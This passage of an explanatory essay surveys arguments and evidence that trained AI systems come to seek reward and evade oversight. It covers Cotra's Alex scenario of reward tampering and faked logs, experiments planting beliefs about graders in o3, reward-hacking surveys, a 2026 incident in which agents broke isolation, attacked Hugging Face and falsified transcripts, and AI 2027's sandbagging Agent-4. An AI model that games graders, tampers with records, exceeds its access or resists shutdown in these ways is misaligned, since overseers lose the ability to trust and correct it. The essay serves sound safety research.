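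The *Appendices* describe other ways Alex might use Magma's computers to raise its ratings. It might edit its wrong predictions before raters read the log, change the rating page so that a thumbs-down registers as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee with ideas that would earn a promotion. Cotra was unsure whether Alex would try such things in the laboratory. Magma would find them much more alarming than flattery, and flattery may usually be easier.

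Some researchers told Cotra that training might favour honesty even where it scores slightly worse, since honesty may be an especially simple or natural strategy. She thought this was dangerous to rely on, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a great scientist yet happen to miss the dishonest strategies that score better. Her argument is a good reason not to count on training to produce honesty, but it doesn't show that training reliably finds the highest-scoring strategy.

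Cotra worries that Alex has learned something other than honesty, and that Magma will find out what it has learned only when far more is at stake. The harm would be limited if Alex only slanted its answers to please its raters, much as students, consultants and politicians do with the people who judge them.

### When the raters lose track

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies and connects them to the internet. The copies design chips, robots and software, and their work pays for more copies and makes each copy more capable. Magma keeps training them on the results. Cotra compares the researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

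The researchers can no longer judge whether a factory in Tulsa should make more widgets this quarter, so they reward Alex based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off. In the laboratory, someone examined an answer before giving it a high grade. Now Alex can earn a high grade as long as nothing looks wrong from a distance, and copies of Alex produce much of what people see.

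At some point Alex can expect more reward from seizing control of its grades than from working for good ones. It can't always get the maximum while people are in charge, because training works only if better results earn more reward. Cotra doesn't claim to know what "maximize reward" would mean to Alex, but she considers three possibilities.

Alex's goal might be to maximise the number recorded in Magma's data centre. It would then have reason to seize the data centre, write in the highest score and stop anyone from changing it back, which is known as reward tampering.

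Alex might instead care about certain people entering a high number. Editing the database wouldn't achieve that, but taking those people hostage and forcing them to enter high scores would. Every score would then come from an authorised rater who knew it was false.

Or Alex might care about people believing that it is doing a good job, which would require deceiving them thoroughly. If they asked for bug reports or logs of what the copies were doing, Alex could show them impressive records it had made up. Cotra compares this to a Potemkin village, a false front put up for a visitor, and to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. She thinks this deception is more realistic given that Alex would have written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all its hardware. Alex could also change people's beliefs directly, through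 drugs or indoctrination, or kill the people who were hardest to fool.

Each case would need a different defence. An independent check on the data centre could expose invented logs, but it wouldn't help a rater held at gunpoint. Guarding the raters wouldn't stop Alex from editing the database.

Alex could seize a data centre much more easily than the whole world, but it might still have a reason to defeat humanity. People would try to take the data centre back, and Cotra expects Alex to defend it against them. This argument is convincing if Alex wants high scores for ever. A model that wanted only a high score on today's task might settle for a brief break-in, which would give people a warning.

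Christiano's 2021 story also ends with false records, but many different systems corrupt them, and it is unclear how much those systems coordinate. In Cotra's story, Magma's copies of Alex come from the same training and probably share whatever motives it produced, so a copy that audits the logs may have little reason to expose the copy that forged them. Cotra accepted that separate models nearly as capable as Alex might supervise it better than people could, but she thought it far from straightforward to make this a reliable safeguard.

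### What a caught attempt teaches

Alex might also misjudge its chances and act too early. Magma would then give the attempt a large negative reward, search past records for similar behaviour and penalize that too. Cotra expected this to greatly reduce detectable bad behaviour, but also to make Alex more patient, since Magma could not penalize it after a successful takeover.

Christiano called this a fork in the road in his 2023 talk and credited Cotra with raising it. As in his example of the wrecked server, punishment may teach a system to avoid bad behavior or only to avoid getting caught.

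If people eventually detect and punish every kind of cheating short of a takeover, smaller offences will lower the final score of a system that cares about it. Christiano therefore thought it fairly likely that people wouldn't see cheating grow steadily bolder. They might see some clumsy early attempts and then good behaviour that could come from either branch of the fork.

Researchers couldn't tell from a clean record which branch they were on. If they consider the two equally likely, and both would produce a year without incidents, the odds are still even at the end of that year. To find out, they would have to give Alex a real chance to take over, which nobody could safely do, and Alex might recognise a staged one. Cotra repeats Christiano's suggestion that a model could wait for a sign too hard to fake, such as the factoring of an extremely large number.

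Christiano said people would learn more from cruder systems. If AI systems just wanted to control their own computer for thirty seconds, there would be plenty of strange local failures to study. The danger comes from turning each failure into a training example of what not to do. He thought people would be tempted to do this even if AI systems had taken over a whole country. People could stop training such systems instead, but he doubted they would stop easily. He didn't expect them to give up on language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

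None of this shows that training leads to the bad outcome. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the "tens of percent".

Cotra's *Appendices* explain why she thought experiments in 2022 could reveal little about the question. The models of the time weren't capable enough to play the training game, so studying them was a bit like aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether human visitors would conquer their planet. This made her argument hard to test, but she said she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted that training would fail to produce the behaviour it rewarded, for example that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead. Researchers have since been able to test newer models directly for reward-seeking.

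### Whether a model comes to want its reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the idea that a model trained by reward will come to want reward. Turner imagined a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the calculations that led to the action, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. Turner saw no reason for the robot to seize the button after working out that it causes the updates, since training had never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button, because retraining itself to press buttons would stop it from clearing up rubbish.

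Rewarding an agent can select for desires other than a desire for reward. If the robot receives reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, training favours a robot that wants rubbish in the bin just as strongly as one that wants the reward. Like Clarke and Martin, Turner pointed to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mainly want other things. Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only under conditions that don't hold in the real world. If they did, he wrote, your learning algorithm could force you to cross the world to take cocaine. The proofs require the agent to try every possible action, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself.

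Christiano replied in the comments on Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He expected training to favour this over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the outcome depended on how often earning reward differs from doing the task. He thought a model might plausibly keep trying to complete the task if the two differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward. But if there are always small differences, as when people give the marks, a model can almost always do slightly better by predicting the marks. The 300 misjudged questions in the example above are differences of this kind.

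Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied to Christiano that an agent might come to care about the task early in training. Once it understood its situation, it could deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it cared about. This helps if the task was what people wanted, but the agent could protect an unwanted goal in the same way.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without using a model of the world to plan. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

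Turner also said he hadn't yet analysed systems that start as language models. These systems learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts they already have about what the grader will like. His argument is therefore weaker for a model like Magma's than for a robot that has learned only about rubbish and bins.

Cotra's argument doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. She thought Alex could easily end up with a complicated set of other motives, but that almost any of them would be easier to pursue if people stopped controlling and retraining it. Even a wish to help people wouldn't have kept Alex honest in the laboratory. A helpful model that refused to mislead its raters would have scored lower, and training would have pushed it to change its goal or act on it less openly. Cotra also considered whether moral scruples might stop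 Alex from seizing power, as they stop most people from stealing. She replied that people wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel against a group that had different values and near-absolute control over them.

If Cotra is right, Turner's objection matters more for what happens to the measurements than for the risk of takeover. If Alex wants reward, it has a lasting reason to fake its grades, but if it wants something else, it can stop faking them once it is strong enough, like the power-seeking systems that Christiano considered in 2021.

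Her answer assumes that Alex's motives are ambitious. A robot whose only goal is to keep one room tidy would gain little from controlling the world. Cotra bases Alex's ambition on her assumption that companies race forward, under which Magma deliberately trains Alex to make creative plans for long-term, open-ended goals. But a model could learn to plan for such goals without having any of its own, and the essay gives better reasons to expect the planning ability than the goals.

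### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), using a more formal argument about an idealised agent. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*) with the example of a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, a program turns the image into a number, and an agent learns which actions make that number rise.

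The agent can explain its rewards as depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers are usually the same. But suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will be 0.4 if it depends on the box and 1 if it depends on the camera. The program reads the card and sends a reward of 1. No observation can refute the camera explanation, because the reward always comes from what the camera sees.

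The Hear This Idea interviewer asked why people couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen said there was no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models now act on requests like this, but developers train them to do so partly with ratings, so a model might still learn to pursue high ratings instead of doing what was asked.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, so the camera explanation will occur to it. That is reasonable for an advanced agent, but Turner's objection still applies, because an agent can know where its reward comes from without wanting that reward. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that learns its goal from its rewards and would therefore revise its goal to fit them. Turner questions whether training produces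 agents of that kind.

The agent must also not start with a strong bias toward the view that the number on the box is what matters. This is questionable for systems trained on human writing, in which people usually treat a gauge as standing for something else. Such a system might start with that bias and never consider the card worth trying.

Another assumption is that the agent understands the value of information and can test the two explanations cheaply. Suppose it gives the camera explanation a 10% chance and expects the box to show 0.4 for the next 1,000 steps. If the camera explanation is right, using the card would add 0.6 per step, or 600 in total. A test is then worth about 0.1 × 600 = 60, and costs almost nothing. But people might respond by switching the agent off, which would lose it the 400 it expected anyway. If the chance of that is p, the test is worthwhile only when

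(1 − p) × 60 > p × 400,

which means when p is below about 13%. Supervision can therefore prevent the experiment. It could also lead the agent to wait until nobody is watching, much as Alex might.

The agent must also be able to interfere with its reward and overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that an agent limited to a few simple actions might find no way to interfere, but that internet access opens up many. The article says stopping an advanced agent would be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at Go. The comparison fits early agents less well because people might be able to unplug them, which the rules of Go don't allow.

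Holding up a card harms no one, so the argument needs another step to reach disaster. The agent would want to keep its reward high indefinitely and could always use more energy to guard against some remaining threat. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced one "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The conclusion follows only if the agent keeps pursuing ever smaller gains, because an agent satisfied with a 99.9% chance of keeping its reward would leave the remaining resources alone.

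Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only rewards in the near future, so it has no reason to attempt a takeover that takes months. An imitation learner copies what people do instead of seeking reward. A quantilizer chooses at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of searching for the best one. A risk-averse agent avoids actions that might turn out badly. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

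Some of these designs would give up the inventive long-range planning that Magma wants from Alex, so a company racing forward might not use them. They are also hard to build. When Hear This Idea asked Cohen what problem he was stuck on, he said he had worked out some of the theory for a pessimistic agent, one that plans for bad outcomes, and was trying to make it run efficiently in practice.

Everitt and colleagues propose having the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function. It would then gain nothing by rewriting that function, because high scores under a new one wouldn't count. This wouldn't stop it from holding a card in front of the camera. To prevent that, they suggest basing reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. An agent that knew the box still showed 0.4 would then gain nothing from the card. But its designers would need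 a way to read that belief inside the agent, which is the problem the owners of the diamond vault couldn't solve.

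## Whether trained models pursue their grade

A record of good behaviour can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Turner, because a model that pursues a high grade and one that pursues what its developers intend act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

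In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried this on o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used four versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change how it acts.

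### Planting a belief about the grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the belief by further training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the grader had a particular preference.

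Most of these tastes concerned coding style. A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension, and both work. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It might be seeking reward, but it might also assume that users like them too. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite tastes. Copy A of the model learned that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, while copy B learned the reverse. The measure is

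grader gap = A's rate of comprehensions − B's rate of comprehensions.

If A uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and B in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that sides with users and zero for one that ignores both users and the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other tests, the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap less reliable as a guide than the change in the gap between versions of the same model.

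For each version of o3, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. They then compared the copies' coding style on 14 tests. On average, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the idea that later versions simply absorb documents better. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but it was smaller and less certain on two of the other tests.

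Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the broken-promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the model believes the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
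|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the late version's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early version's by about 2. The late version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

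A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was fairly honest. Cotra's story depends on this kind of misleading good behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. The researchers' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal. Beliefs about the grader clearly influenced o3's behaviour, so Turner's objection is weaker here. Still, o3 had no chance to seize control of its own grading in the tests. OpenAI also gave the released model safety training, which might have reduced the effect or made it harder to see.

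The grader gap also grew in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, adds that this difference matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

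### Why varied training might favour it

The rise in o3 comes from a single training run, and one attempt to repeat the result in another model has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by a LessWrong user called vigji, describes a version of the experiment on Olmo 3. Olmo is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or something particular to o3's training may have caused the effect. A course project on one model can't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

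Training on a wide variety of tasks may be one cause of reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 10,000 exercises split equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind of task is useful in 1,000 exercises. With 1,000 kinds of task, it is useful in only 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 either way, so greater variety gives training fewer chances to reinforce each narrow trick but just as many to reinforce reward-seeking.

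*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if the system hardly ever does it at first. The threshold is roughly a straight line when variety and the initial frequency of this reasoning are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that frequency requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

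Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) generalises such arguments. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

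Doing what the user asked also works across many environments, so training on varied tasks doesn't favour reward-seeking over obedience unless some of those tasks have graders that reward something other than what the user asked for. Finnveden's reply to Turner relied on the same kind of mismatch. Adding many new tasks with accurate graders might strengthen obedience just as much, but in practice many graders are easy to fool.

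### How often models cheat

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI explained that it had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that this model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. A model could pick up this habit without ever thinking about its score. Reward hacking, the term researchers use for high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted, is therefore weaker evidence for Cotra's story than a model that changes its behaviour to suit its grader.

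Much of the cheating in Rogero's survey looks more deliberate. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a programming test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another test. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

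These figures don't measure a general rate of cheating. The 80% is a share of attempts, while the 63% is a share of successes only. Looking up a published fix is also less serious than altering a test, and a human programmer might consider it sensible. The research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of misreporting success or weakening checks.

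Asking models not to cheat had little effect in a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites. They cheated 80% of the time both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked them not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked them to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. All these figures are multiples of five, which may mean that METR ran few attempts with each prompt, so the differences could be due to chance.

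It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, the same was true except among Claude models, and on a third, more capable models cheated less overall. Rogero is more confident that the methods of cheating have become more elaborate. When the developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

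The survey gives no overall figure for how often models mention the grader in their written reasoning. In one benchmark, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, but models often presented the cheating as legitimate problem-solving, so that figure doesn't show how often they reasoned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues provide a closer measure, from tests they built to bring out reward-seeking. Two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at one in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted to suit a grader without writing about it.

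Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, since a model can be aware of a grader and still do what the user asked.

Written reasoning may also become less informative once developers punish what they find there. OpenAI researchers used a monitor to look for cheating in models' reasoning. When they made the monitor part of the reward, they found that models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Christiano and Cotra had feared that punishment would have this effect. In this case, researchers could still see the cheating because they had another way to check the results.

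There is also evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour. Rogero reports that when Anthropic let a model learn to cheat in training, it became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though that method also has gaps.

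### What 1,200 agents did to pass a test

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

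Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later studied what happened. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, had written the story about Alex four years earlier. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

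Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Within hours, the agents had already worked out a general way to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string and would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

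The scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. False beliefs about a grader also changed what a model did in the o3 experiment, but those beliefs had been planted, while these agents formed theirs from the paper describing the test.

The agents' cooperation doesn't fit the idea that each one simply wanted the highest score for itself. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Some of these volunteers had little to lose, since they already believed their task was impossible or thought they had disqualified themselves, and other agents used this argument to press them to take part. But the investigators also saw a general inclination to help "peers", and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. The agents realised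 that the activity was unethical and outside their task.

### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions and collected data at their request. They focused on July 7–13. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

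OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They could not read OpenAI's separate report before it came out, and they did not check its claims. Outsiders rarely get this much access to an AI company, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI for nearly all of their evidence.

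The investigators also depended on records that the agents had tried to alter. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. They discovered this on their second-to-last day, so a visit two days shorter would probably have missed it. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but human reviewers use the same transcripts.

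The 7% figure includes only the falsification that the investigators noticed. In 1,000 transcripts, that would be 70 known cases. If reviewers catch nine in ten, the true number is about 78, and if they catch half, it is 140. But if careful falsification leaves no trace that a reviewer would recognise, the 70 known cases are almost no help in estimating how many others there are. Wijk and colleagues saw only small and relatively obvious cases. They could not rule out more extensive ones, because an agent that altered its records more thoroughly might also have hidden the changes better.

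The investigators also could not say what happened after July 13. The agents they studied had not found a way to change old records by then, but the investigators could not rule out that some did later. The message board offered a second source, since its messages were in a different system from the transcripts. Towards the end of the period, though, agents gained administrator access to that system as well, so neither source was clearly an independent check after that.

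According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had earlier exploited the same internal system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only in early July, when the system crashed. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate. Rogero argues that training models while their cheating succeeds makes them more likely to cheat again, but the July investigation did not cover the earlier training, so it does not independently test that claim.

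### A step towards takeover, or too much persistence

Cotra thinks the incident was a major warning. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months before, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, hundreds of agents divided up long projects, attacked another company and worked on covering their tracks. Some projects outlasted the agents that started them.

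Cotra argues that if behaviour changed by as much again, agents might try to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as it released them. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the company and of future AI development, at a time when governments and armed forces relied on its systems. In August 2026 she expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, a secret deployment, within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then. The 50% is an impression, since there is no agreed scale for how far an incident is from takeover, and each later step could fail.

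A reader of Cotra's account suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI had given many agents tasks they couldn't complete honestly, and some ran on a model known for its persistence. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who reasoned about falsifying records always wanted to fool the scorer, not people. They recorded their plans openly in their written reasoning. The agents also became less interested in the Hugging Face attack once it had produced little that would help them fool the scorer, although many of their runs had also ended by then.

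But the task was to exploit a particular flaw. When that looked impossible, the agents gave up on it but kept trying to get a passing score. This is reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, so the simpler explanation supports part of Cotra's 2022 argument, even though it makes the incident sound less sinister.

The two accounts differ more over what the agents would do after passing. An agent that wants only to pass today's test has no use for a months-long secret deployment. It can still do serious damage while trying to pass, as Hugging Face discovered, but people would have a chance to stop it and repair the harm. Cotra's path to takeover needs agents that keep working together after their own tasks are over. The investigators saw only a week of behaviour under unusual conditions, which is too little to show such a lasting aim. They did find agents eager to help the group when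 this didn't benefit their own task, which persistence alone doesn't explain.

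## Stories of AI research that only looks good

The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records to fool an automated scorer. In another group of failure stories, AI systems do research and produce a paper, a set of results or a safety assessment that convinces readers but is unsound. These failures don't require tampering with a camera or a log, because readers' judgment is the measure of the work.

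### Faked results and a falling chart

In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on his blog, Cold Takes. The story assumes that people prepare little for dangerous AI and deal with problems as they appear. It opens with customer service chatbots, some of which give false information or unsafe advice. Companies deliberately provoke bad answers and train the chatbots not to give them. The problems become much rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.

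Later, AI systems do much of the world's scientific research, including research on AI. Some fake data in their reports to show that new algorithms beat old ones. Companies use the new algorithms for a while, until something behaves unexpectedly and engineers find that performance hasn't improved. The systems apparently faked the data because people rewarded reports of improvement.

A company could block this fraud by having a separate program test each algorithm and fill in the results table, leaving the AI to write only the text around it. Even without that precaution, people who use an algorithm that doesn't work will eventually notice, whereas a false safety assessment may go unnoticed until the system it describes does something dangerous.

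The companies train against every fraud they find, and the number of incidents falls. In an imagined debate, one employee points to a chart of the decline and projects that a big enough model would essentially never cause an incident. A colleague worries, as Cotra did about Alex, that the systems have only become more patient and better at avoiding discovery.

The chart shows only the frauds that people discovered. If systems commit 1,000 frauds in a year and people discover half of them, the chart shows 500. If it shows 50 the next year, the systems may have committed 100 frauds and people again found half, or they may have committed another 1,000 and people found 5%.

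In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky suggested telling these apart with random audits, in which people make an extra effort to establish the truth in a few cases chosen by chance. An audit that uncovered every fraud in a random tenth of the year's work would find about 10 if there were 100 in total, and about 100 if there were 1,000. But auditors may be unable to establish the truth about research that few people understand.

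The essay contrasts AI with cars. A test crash shows fairly well what would happen in a real one, and the manufacturer can recall the cars if a fault slips through. Karnofsky nicknamed four reasons why tests of AI may be less reliable. The chart is an example of the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while seeming unusually clean. Investigators established his doping only years later. The King Lear problem, which also arises with Alex, is that nobody can safely test how a system would behave once it had power over people. The lab mice problem is that early models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried researchers, though this has eased now that researchers can experiment on models such as o3. The first contact problem is that systems far more capable than people would be unlike anything researchers have studied.

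In Karnofsky's story, researchers learn to read some of what happens inside AI systems, and they often find hints that a system is aiming for power. Other studies supposedly show that the systems are safe. Karnofsky suggests that these studies might come from people who want to keep building, from careless researchers, or from people AI systems have bribed or manipulated. While the dispute continues, AI systems take over companies and then countries. Karnofsky did not consider his argument "anywhere near watertight". He thought training by reward might work as intended, especially if people avoided mistakes in their ratings.

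### Honest where someone can check

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in more detail how a company might judge its own models. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. By spring 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any person.

Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures. It also makes weak results look exciting with statistical tricks that human scientists use, such as p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting the ones that appear to work. If someone tests 20 useless treatments, and each test has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. The data behind a p-hacked result can be entirely accurate. Agent-3 sometimes makes up data too, though less often after honesty training.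 OpenBrain can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

The training works on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and reward only the honest ones. On more philosophical questions, nobody can say for certain what the truthful answer is, so training can reward only what sounds truthful, and Agent-3 still tells people what they want to hear. When staff ask about the dangers of the AI race, for example, it gives a measured answer that matches their views. *AI 2027* describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not hostile, since it does what looks good to OpenBrain without plotting against the company.

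There is also too much work for people to check. They need several days to check what one copy of Agent-3 does in one day, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. If a day's output from one copy takes a person three days to check, the copies create 600,000 person-days of checking every day, and a staff of 1,000 could check about 1/600 of the work. Agent-2, an older and weaker model, does most of the supervision.

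OpenBrain gives Agent-3 the same experiment twice, wiping the model's memory in between and describing the purpose differently, and treats conflicting results as suspicious. It also stages temptations, such as an activist who offers to move the model to a computer that nobody monitors. Comparing answers is a good way to catch a model that answers inconsistently, but it would miss one that gives the same pleasing answer every time.

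By September 2027, Agent-3 has to supervise Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and knows what looks good to Agent-3. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. It does most of its work properly, because people would notice if it didn't, but it deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the problem.

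OpenBrain's safety team collects several clues, but each has an innocent explanation.

| What the team observes | If Agent-4 is working against the company | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances added to Agent-4 improve its work on some alignment tasks | they interrupt an effort to do the work badly | some changes help a model for no clear reason |
| Probes of its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover | it is planning both | the probes raise false alarms |
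| It behaves well in staged tests | it recognises them, because they are shorter and simpler than its real work | it is well behaved |
| Other models, made misaligned on purpose, stay misaligned through training | training would have left its aims in place | it had no such aims |

The clues are stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose the team starts with a 20% chance that Agent-4 is working against the company, and that the results from the disturbances and from the probes are each three times as likely if it is. Either clue alone raises the chance to 43%, and both raise it to 69% if they are independent. That is well short of proof, but it is too high a risk to leave Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, as OpenBrain does.

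The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Others answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and in the other it slows down and shuts off Agent-4, and people keep control. A later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, explores what might happen if such a system resisted being shut down.

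*AI 2027* presents its account of Agent-4's motives as a best guess. It also assumes that models stop reasoning in readable text and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. It says the story would be more optimistic if models still reasoned mostly in plain English, because misalignment would be much easier to notice.

### What a heavy user saw

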